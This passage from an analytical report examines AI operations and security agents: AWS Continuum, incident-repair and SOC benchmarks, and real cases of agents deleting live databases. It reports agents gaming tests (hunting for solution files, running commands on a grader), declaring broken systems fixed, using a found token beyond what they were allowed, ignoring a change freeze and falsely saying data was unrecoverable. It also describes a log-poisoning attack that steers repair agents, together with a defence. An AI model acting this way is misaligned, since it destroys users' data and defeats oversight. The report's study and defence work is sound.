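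The validation phase should remove many false alarms, because an attack that works in a test is much stronger evidence than a warning from a scanner. AWS uses the same system to check the patch. This can show that the attack no longer works, but the shop needs a different test to confirm that customers can still pay.

Continuum starts in "learn mode", in which it explains each recommendation and a person has to approve it. The customer can later move it to "enforce mode" for chosen categories of flaw and levels of risk. In that mode it applies pre-approved fixes itself, as The Decoder reports in *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security, launches two services*. A customer might, for instance, let Continuum block outside access to test servers but keep human approval for anything that affects payments. AWS says customers can change these limits at any time.

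In December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Continuum for threats, which responds to attacks on running applications. Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* reports that Continuum combines signals from several tools, investigates, and can isolate resources or quarantine credentials (passwords and access keys). This brings it much closer to Microsoft's attack disruption, since both can remove access before anyone has reviewed the case. But Continuum can also cut off cloud resources that the business's customers depend on.

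The announcement doesn't make it entirely clear whether the service needs human approval by default. Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026) describes a service that stops attacks without human intervention but can also propose steps and ask for approval. AWS's general description of Continuum says it starts by proposing actions for a person to approve. Customers should therefore check the setting before they connect it to a live application, especially since stopping an attack in progress is often too urgent to wait for a reviewer, while fixing a flaw usually isn't.

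AWS announced two other previews at the same time. The first blocks malicious open-source packages and tools for AI agents before people or agents install them. Wrongly blocking one would usually just delay a developer, so doing it without approval is less risky than isolating a live server without approval. The second lists a company's AI agents, including unregistered ones.

At the December launch, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from months to minutes. According to ITPro, he also said that major customers had already seen significant gains with Continuum, but the report gives no figures. Both claims come from the company selling the product, and neither shows how often Continuum's fixes work or break something.

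### Competing products and the models they use

CrowdStrike, Google and Palo Alto Networks compete with Microsoft and AWS in automated security. InfoQ (2026) compares Continuum with Google AI Threat Defense and Microsoft's MDASH. Google's product can scan applications on several companies' clouds, while Microsoft and AWS tie theirs more closely to their own services. A company that uses several clouds may prefer Google's product because attackers can move between clouds, but a product built into one cloud may have more detail on what runs there.

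Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget in *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* that the field is now moving toward finding flaws, checking them, fixing them and verifying the fixes. She named Google Cloud, GitHub, GitLab, Harness and Datadog among the companies with similar features. In June 2026, she placed adoption of agents that do this work somewhere between the early-adopter and early-majority stages.

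Like Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, Continuum depends on other companies' language models. AWS says Continuum uses several models and picks whichever performs best at each task. They include Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and AWS plans to add GPT-6.2 Cyber. Continuum also exchanges findings with Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence platform. When a developer writes code with OpenAI's Codex, Daybreak looks for flaws and sends any it finds to Continuum, which considers how the customer's AWS systems are set up and recommends which flaws to fix.

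A new model can change an agent's decisions, so a customer running Continuum in enforce mode would be safer returning to learn mode for a while after a major model change.

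## How accurately agents diagnose faults and investigate attacks in tests

Researchers can measure an agent's accuracy by breaking a system on purpose, because they then know the right answer in advance. A standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark. In one benchmark from October 2026, the best agent repaired 64% of planted cloud faults. The security benchmarks described here mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence of what current agents can do.

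### Planting a fault in a running system

AIOpsLab is a test framework from Microsoft Research. As *RIVA* (2026) describes, it starts an application made of many small services, sends it simulated traffic and plants a fault. It also supplies the logs and measurements that an agent needs to investigate. AIOpsLab has 48 tasks and divides an incident into four parts with separate scores. If the fault were a wrong network port on a social network's user service, the agent would have to do the following:

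- Detection: recognize that something is wrong.
- Localization: name the user service as the source.
- Root cause: identify the wrong port number.
- Mitigation: restore the service.

Separate scores show which of these an agent is bad at. But a real incident is one continuous job, and a wrong idea at the start can spoil everything after it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, therefore have the agent handle the whole incident. Their benchmark contains 90 problems on live systems run by Kubernetes, and the port fault is one of them. It runs as follows:

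1. The test software starts the social network and simulates its users.
2. A fault injector changes the user service's port, and users' requests begin to fail.
3. The agent reads logs, measurements and settings. Agents typically run about 19 to 28 read commands before they change anything.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each on the faulty component, the type of fault and the extent of the damage. Seven must be "yes".
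5. The agent repairs the system and declares that it has finished.
6. Ordinary code checks that the fault is gone and that the application is healthy again.

Suppose the agent reports that a broken network connection has cut off the user service. It has found the right component and might also describe the damage correctly, which would earn six points. But it has named the wrong type of fault, so the diagnosis fails. If it then restarts the service, the port number stays wrong and the repair fails too.

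Grading with a language model could make the scores unreliable. To check this, Clark and colleagues had a human expert grade 100 diagnoses, and the expert agreed with the model on 95.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stratus is a specialized operations agent that some of the same researchers built.

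| Agent and model | 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, an older benchmark | 43 similar problems | 13 problems of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The new kinds include hardware faults and failures with two interacting causes. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors and the databases stored on it crashed. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none of them examined the disk. The models tested date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since come out, so the scores may understate what agents can do now.

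Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with unrelated minor disturbances in the background, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Every agent then diagnosed fewer faults correctly. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

### Earlier benchmarks and their weaknesses

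ITBench contains 94 scenarios, 42 of them in site reliability. Early agents solved only 13.8% of the reliability tasks and 25.2% of the security tasks, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). ITBench counts a fault as repaired when its alert clears, which is a weak standard. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the defect. They add that in both AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find and switch off the program that injects the fault.

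OpenRCA tests agents on recordings instead of a live system. It has 335 failures and 68 GB of logs, measurements and traces (records of each request's path through the services), and the agent only has to name the cause. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11% at first. In November 2026, *DataTrace* (2026) reported that even strong models solved well under half. Recordings make the test easy to repeat, but the agent can't make a change and see how the system responds, which is how engineers often check a diagnosis they are unsure of.

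An agent can also name the right cause for bad reasons. A successor, OpenRCA 2.0, checks the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer. *DataTrace* reports that OpenRCA 2.0's developers found that the evidence didn't support a large share of the correct answers. An engineer who has to approve a repair needs to see the evidence, because a one-line summary doesn't show whether the diagnosis was sound or a lucky guess.

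### Repairs that have to last

The newest cloud results come from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at two companies and several other institutions. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks in three applications, giving each agent an hour and limited permissions. In one task, the agent had to find and repair two faults the researchers had planted in a business management program, one in the limit on database connections and one in the queue for background jobs.

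A repair passes only if the application runs normally for three minutes under continuing traffic after the agent stops. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and change nothing outside the permitted settings. It must leave protected data intact, so an agent can't pass by emptying a queue that still holds customers' orders.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing 64.3% of the time at its best reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The other eight models ranged from 26% to 44%. Twenty tasks are too few to rank the top two reliably. The scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of a company's incidents, because the designers aimed for tasks that expose weaknesses in current models.

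Half of the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with usable records, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. Of the 41% that failed, about half did so because the agent stopped before the application had recovered. Often the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records that the agent hadn't cleaned up. Most of the rest failed a safety check, for instance because the agent fixed a connection limit but then raised it above the permitted maximum.

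On tasks with several faults, agents also often made only part of the reference repair. This happened in 595 runs, of which only 15 passed, yet the agents declared the work complete in 549 of them. An engineer therefore still has to check the service when such an agent reports "resolved".

Giving the models more time to reason helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the average cost per run more than doubled. Fu and colleagues suggest that agents need to test the application under load and then leave a working repair alone. The preprint's model scores imply about 1,860 failed runs, but its failure analysis counts 1,948, so the percentages may not be exact.

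Some agents also tried to pass without doing the work. Fu and colleagues found that every model tried this, with methods ranging from searching for solution files to making a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix. The rates are uncertain because a language model judged which runs counted as attempts, and different judges sometimes disagreed. In an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own commands on the grading system.

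### Questions about simulated attacks

Security benchmarks more often test whether a model can find or interpret evidence than whether it can contain an attack. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks, including ransomware and the takeover of an email account, on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells security agents, but anyone can rerun the benchmark.

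Each of the 589 questions in the test set is about an attack, and the agent searches 57 tables of logs to answer it. In one example, the agent has to find an account's security identifier, a code that Windows uses internally. The shortest solution is to look up the user's ID and then use it to find the identifier. An agent running GPT-4o took a longer route, finding the user ID in the sign-in records and then going through two email logs, but it reached the right answer.

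A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn part of a point for evidence found along the way:

evidence one step before the answer = 0.4

evidence two steps before the answer = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

An agent that submitted the user ID instead of the security identifier would score 0.4, so an average score of 0.6 doesn't mean the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly.

GPT-4o scored 0.293, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 0.606, the highest in the published comparison. That is fast progress, and models from late 2026 may score higher.

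In a separate test with GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the alerts and left only the raw logs. With only the alerts, the agent scored 0.459. It depended heavily on other software having already detected the attack. Alerts are an advantage in this test because the researchers generated the questions from the alert records, but an attack that triggers no alert would probably be harder for the agent in practice too.

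Microsoft (2025) compared newer models against 56.3%, the score it gave for the best prompting methods. In Wu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o reached that score with up to three attempts per question. The software used the grader's score to decide whether to try again and kept the best attempt. A SOC could not select an investigation this way because it has no answer key. With one attempt and the same style of prompt, GPT-4o scored 35.4%.

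Meta and CrowdStrike's CyberSOCEval tests reading comprehension. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) describes questions about what malicious software did when run in an isolated environment, including the processes it started and its network traffic. Other questions cover published reports on attackers. All are multiple choice, and more than one option can be correct. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the main score counts an answer only if the model picks all the correct options and no others. A second score gives partial credit. If A, C and D are correct, a model that picks only A and C gets 0 on the main score and two-thirds on the second. Reading comprehension is useful to an analyst, but the test doesn't require the model to decide which logs to search or whether to disable an account.

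### Triage on a simulated company network

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test closer to a junior analyst's job. The test, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded activity through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert, searches for evidence and then dismisses or escalates the alert. The sample contains 1,247 alerts raised during a four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack.

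The researchers tested five common ways of organizing an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, did best but missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four investigated or checked their work at greater length, and the worst of them missed 70.2%.

One reason was that agents treated an empty search as evidence that no attack had happened. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. But a search can also return nothing because the agent chose the wrong computer or the wrong hour. Asking the agent to review its own decisions made the results worse, with one method correcting 16 wrong decisions but reversing 79 right ones.

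Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same GPT-4.1 model, it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This improvement suggests that many of the earlier mistakes came from poor organization of the work as well as from the model's limited ability.

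However, the test is easier than it looks. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server rejected, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would miss 2.2% of the attack alerts and raise no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the sample has little variety. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Tests on other attacks and with 2026's strongest models would be more informative.

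### Analysts working with AI

Most of these benchmarks test an agent alone, whereas analysts often use AI as an assistant. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews earlier field research and finds that practitioners consistently see AI as an aid to analysts, not a replacement for their decisions. It also notes that there is little evidence on how language models fit into daily work in a live SOC.

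Bono's randomized trial, described earlier, compared analysts with and without AI, but only on phishing reports. A similar trial on longer investigations could show how often analysts accept a convincing but wrong account of an attack.

Comparisons with experts on the same tasks would also help, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. Fu and colleagues report that in DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of database faults, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

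### From tests to production

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair. In SREGym, agents repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly. Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. A company avoids much of this risk if it lets an agent investigate but leaves the repair to engineers. Agents in SREGym also repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed, partly because a familiar remedy sometimes works whatever the cause.

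Nearly all the cloud tasks contain a fault that the agent can find and repair. In production, many alerts are harmless and require no action. ORCA-bench, a diagnosis benchmark that Fu and colleagues describe, is unusual because 195 of its 1,079 cases contain no fault. An agent tested only on broken systems may not learn when to leave a system alone, and its developers won't find out how often it makes unneeded repairs to a healthy service.

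Benchmarks also tend to leave out what a company's staff know. In the earlier firewall example, an agent might have no record that the security team added the rule on purpose to block the payment company. A test designer who planted the same rule as a fault would mark removing it as correct.

Severe events are rare, so small benchmarks can't measure how agents handle them. If an agent solved all 90 SREGym problems once, its true failure rate on similar problems could still be about 3%. It might do much worse on an outage as unusual as Amazon's in October 2025. Benchmarks usually give such an outage the same weight as one misconfigured port, although the outage could cost a company more than all its other incidents that year.

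Small samples also make scores unstable. In three attempts at each of SREGym's 13 problems of new kinds, Claude Code succeeded 28.2% of the time without background disturbances and 48.7% of the time with them. Disturbances are unlikely to make faults easier to solve, so the difference is more likely due to chance.

An average also conceals whether an agent is consistent. A score of 64% could mean that it always solves the same 64% of tasks, in which case a company could learn which incidents to give it. It could also mean that the agent has a 64% chance on every task. It would then handle three identical incidents in a row correctly only about 26% of the time:

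0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26

Even a much better agent would fail often at the scale of a large company. With 90% success per incident, the expected number of failures in 1,000 incidents is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

An agent that is 99% accurate still fails in 10 of every 1,000 cases. The harm depends on what the agent does when it fails. If it reports that it can't find the cause and hands over its notes, the company loses a few minutes. If it declares a broken service repaired, the company may not learn of the failure until customers complain.

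## Outages and attacks involving operations agents

An agent with write access can also turn a small fault into a large one. In four cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent deleted a live system or its data. All four were coding agents that developers had connected to production systems, not products like Azure SRE Agent or AWS DevOps Agent. Those products have similar power over live resources, so they could fail in the same way. The four cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because companies have little reason to publish small accidents or count the changes that go well.

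### A deleted course platform

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code agent deleted the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using the agent to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them separate.

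The accident unfolded as follows:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated every resource as missing and began to build a second copy.
2. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realized that something was wrong and stopped the work.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer.
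4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

The command deleted everything in the state file, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a better support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

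Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but the course platform was not in danger until the agent switched to the older state file. If the agent had kept using the newer file, the last command would probably have deleted only the duplicates.

Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it deletes anything, but the agent ran it with an option that skips this confirmation. After that, only Grigorev could stop a mistake, by reading the agent's messages and interrupting it. He caught the first mistake when he saw a list of resources, but missed the second, where the agent's message gave only a reason for the action. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

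### Confusing test systems with live ones

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs applications, deleted the database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which its staff hadn't realized, so the agent could change live records during development. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The agent deleted the database after some queries came back empty. Empty results also misled the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested.

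The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups that could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. SaaStr calls the agent's false answer deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have made up an answer. Replit has since separated test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

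In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had an agent working in a separate test system. The agent used the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited purpose, but it gave access to the company's whole Railway account. No software enforced the agent's written safety rules, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

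The deleted volume held PocketOS's live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies then couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover its data from the past few months. Railway later restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware.

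Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent instead sent its request directly to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Newer models can make the same mistake. An article on a Russian security news site reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

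### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", as quoted by Reuters. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon employees told the newspaper the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved could make them without it.

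Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. It also quotes a senior Amazon employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

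Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. An engineer or a script with the same access could also have deleted the environment without a colleague's approval. AWS's October 2025 outage began when ordinary automation deleted records that were in use.

The misconfigured access explains only why the deletion was possible. A script deletes an environment only if an engineer has written that step, and other engineers can read and test the script first. An engineer who considered deleting a live service would probably check who was using it. Abdelwahab draws a similar comparison in the PocketOS case. Railway's interface treated the agent's request like a script's. A person who runs such a command knows why, but the agent had been working on something unrelated. Abdelwahab was writing for Railway, whose interface allowed the deletion, so he had a reason to stress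 the agent's part. Amazon, which sells Kiro, likewise has a reason to stress the engineer's part.

It is also unclear whether an engineer would have made Kiro's choice, because the public accounts omit details such as what fault Kiro was trying to repair and whether it asked for authorization. The fairest reading is that the outage had two causes, the excessive permissions and the agent's choice, and that removing either would have prevented it, so "not AI" is too strong a claim.

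Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this requires knowing what share of changes agents make. If agents caused two of 20 accidental deletions and made 1% of all changes, their rate of deletions per change would be 11 times that of people. If they instead made 20% of all changes, their rate would be less than half that of people. Amazon's reply didn't include such figures.

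According to a later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, junior and mid-level engineers in Amazon's retail business need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

The Financial Times also linked a second incident to an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false".

### False explanations planted in logs

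No attacker took part in these accidents, but outsiders can also influence an agent through text that ends up in logs, as described earlier, and through support tickets and emails, which they can write in full. An attacker doesn't need the agent's password because the agent does the damage with its own privileges.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should treat cloud logs as untrusted input for this reason. The risk is greater with decoys, which are fake resources that security teams set up to attract intruders. An intruder who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read the text.

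Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an attacker could trick agents that repair cloud faults into choosing a harmful repair. The attacker could use only the application's public interface and knew nothing about its internal workings or its agent. The attacker used the interface to plant a false explanation for errors, along with the harmful repair, in the application's records.

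They used three applications from AIOpsLab, the test framework described earlier, with two designs of agent, the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times:

3 applications × 2 designs × 2 models × 3 repairs × 5 runs = 180 trials

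The agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the trials. A third language model judged whether each agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The trials did not test whether an engineer would have approved the repair.

The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, so the newer model was somewhat more resistant. Both models are now old, and those of late 2026 may resist better still. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model accepted a false explanation only 5% of the time, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

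1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Pasquini and colleagues also tried standard prompt injections, which are explicit instructions to abandon the task. These all failed, even against the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified more than half of them as malicious. False explanations are harder to resist because the agent's job is to find an explanation. They also got past three existing filters for prompt injection, including Microsoft's and Meta's. Telling an agent to ignore instructions it finds in logs would therefore give little protection, since a false explanation need not contain any.

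The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every public entry point it can find and records where the marker appears in the logs. During an investigation, it replaces the text in those places with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

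With this defence, every attack failed, and the agents handled ordinary faults about as well as before. It can miss entry points that the setup didn't find, or text without a regular structure. It also doesn't protect the agents against a malicious tool or other poisoned sources.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on SOC agents too, but didn't test any. The defence would probably suit a SOC less well, because an agent can't judge a suspicious email without reading it, whereas it can usually diagnose a memory leak without knowing what customers typed. An attacker's file names and commands may also be the best evidence of an attack.

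*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a defence that filters observations with a model of cause and effect and has two opposing decision-makers check each response. It doesn't depend on removing outsiders' text, but its guarantees assume that the attacker can distort the data only to a limited degree and that at least one source of data stays trustworthy. A company would need to keep that source out of reach of anyone who broke into its other systems.

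### What human approval would have caught

The accidents and trials have four main causes, and some cases have more than one:

| Cause | Where it occurred | Would approval have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive privilege | All four accidents | Probably, if the approver could see what the agent was about to delete |
| Wrong diagnosis | Replit, and possibly Kiro | Only if the approver knew enough to doubt the diagnosis |
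| Missing evidence | DataTalks.Club and PocketOS | Only if the request included the missing facts |
| Hostile input | Pasquini and colleagues' trials | Not reliably |

Human approval works best against excessive privilege. Someone at PocketOS who read "delete the production database" during a job on the test system would almost certainly have refused. A request that identified the volume only by an ID would have been easier to approve by mistake. The check must also apply to every route the agent can take, because Railway delayed deletions made through its website but not those made through its API.

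In the Replit case, a rule requiring Lemkin's approval for changes would have enforced his freeze. He could have refused without understanding the empty queries, since he wanted no changes at all. In the Kiro case, a colleague could have asked why the repair required deleting a live service. It's less certain that the colleague would have refused, because recreating an environment is sometimes a reasonable repair.

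When an agent lacks evidence, the person approving its action may lack it too. Grigorev didn't know that the agent had switched state files, and the agent's reason for using the "destroy" command made sense for the duplicates. He would probably have refused if he had seen the production database in a list of resources to be deleted. Approval requests should therefore show a command's exact effects as well as the agent's reason for it.

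Hostile input is the hardest case for an approver, because the attacker can design the false explanation to convince people as well as agents. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' trials, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software and added it to its report, which made the false diagnosis more believable. To catch the attack, an engineer would have to check the proposed repair against something the attacker couldn't influence, such as a list of approved software sources.

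Fixed limits can stop some of these actions without relying on anyone's judgment. AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent both refuse to delete resources, and a similar rule covering every way an agent could delete them would have blocked all four accidental deletions. It would not have blocked the three harmful repairs in the trials, because none was a deletion. Preventing those would require other limits, such as a rule against installing software from unknown sources.

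Backups limit the damage when every other check fails, but only if the agent can't delete them. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS each lost their database along with the backups they could see. Both recovered their data because their cloud providers still had a copy.

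## Which actions organizations let AI take without review

Vendors usually let cloud operations agents read data without approval and block them from deleting it. Defaults for actions between these extremes vary more, especially in security. For example, Microsoft's Defender security suite can disable an employee's account without approval, but by default it waits for approval before removing a malicious email from employees' mailboxes. Vendors' manuals document many of these defaults, but there is much less evidence about the settings customers use, because surveys usually measure how much security staff trust AI and seldom cover what they let it do.

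### What makes an action risky

An action is less risky if people can reverse it. Defender for Office 365, which protects company email, removes malicious messages by "soft deletion", moving them to a folder of recoverable items. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, staff can restore the messages only while the mailbox's retention settings keep them. Somebody also has to notice that the action was a mistake, which is unlikely when an alert is wrongly closed.

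How much harm a mistaken action can do depends on its target as well as the type of action. Defender groups all messages that contain the same malicious file or link. If a group has more than 10,000 messages, the software waits for a person to approve the removal, even if the customer has switched on automatic removal. If it mistook a link to the company's payroll site for a malicious one, it could remove 9,000 messages containing that link without approval, but not 15,000.

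Urgency is how much harm occurs while an action waits for approval. Ransomware can encrypt more computers every minute, but fixing a flaw in an isolated test server can usually wait until morning.

The evidence behind these automatic actions varies in strength. Automatic attack disruption, described earlier, acts when Microsoft's software detects an attack in progress with high confidence. Since March 2026, Defender has also offered "proactive user containment", which Microsoft says identifies exposed credentials that attackers might steal and reuse. An employee could therefore lose some access because of a prediction, before anyone has misused the account.

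The closest evidence on whether customers let AI change firewalls without review comes from a survey for Arctic Wolf, which sells security services. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 53% of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers trust AI with narrow actions such as blocking a malicious IP address. Some of them may still require approval for every block.

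The table ranks eight actions roughly by how much harm a mistake can do.

| Action | Reversing a mistake | Blast radius | Harm from waiting | Documented default or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up data | Nothing to reverse, unless the data leak | Usually none | Slower investigations | Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent read without approval |
| Close an alert | Easy, if someone notices | One alert, or a whole missed attack | Little, if the alert is harmless | Microsoft's phishing agent closes alerts it judges harmless without approval |
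| Quarantine an email | Easy while the mailbox keeps the message | One mailbox to thousands | An employee may open the email | Defender for Office 365 asks by default before soft-deleting delivered mail; customers can switch on automatic removal (Microsoft) |
| Isolate a laptop | Takes minutes | One employee | The attack may spread | Attack disruption contains devices without approval and is on by default (Jeffrey Appel's blog) |
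| Disable an account | Quick, but lost work remains | One employee, or everyone who relies on a shared account | The attacker keeps access | Attack disruption disables accounts without approval |
| Change a firewall | Quick, if the old rule is on record | Possibly every customer | Hostile traffic continues | AWS Continuum starts by asking; 53% trust AI to block an address (SecurityInfoWatch). Gap: no general default established |
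| Restart a production service | Nobody can reverse the interruption | All users of the service | The outage continues | Azure SRE Agent asks in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode; AWS DevOps Agent asks before any change. Gap: customer practice |
| Delete data | Only from a backup | Possibly the whole business | Usually little | Both of these agents refuse to delete resources. Gap: customer practice, and defaults for other agents |

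By default, Defender disables accounts without approval but asks for approval before removing an email, even though wrongly disabling an account usually does more harm. This is probably largely because attack disruption, the feature that disables accounts, is meant for attacks in progress and requires high confidence. But malicious emails can be urgent too, since an employee may open one at any moment. Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365* reports that Microsoft extended automatic removal to groups of similar malicious messages in December 2025 but left this off by default.

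Products can also separate investigation from action. Digital Magazin's *Microsoft Defender KI-Agent, Cybersicherheit-Automation* describes Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent, released as a public preview in July 2026. The agent investigates incidents without an analyst starting each step, but doesn't lock accounts or isolate parts of the network on its own.

Some vendors promise human approval for "high-impact" actions, which leaves open what counts as high impact. Microsoft announced Perception, a platform of security agents, in November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026), security teams decide which actions need approval and must approve high-impact ones. A United Nations University article describing Microsoft's documentation uses weaker wording, saying that such actions "can require" approval. If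 approval is optional, customers who never configure it may not get it.

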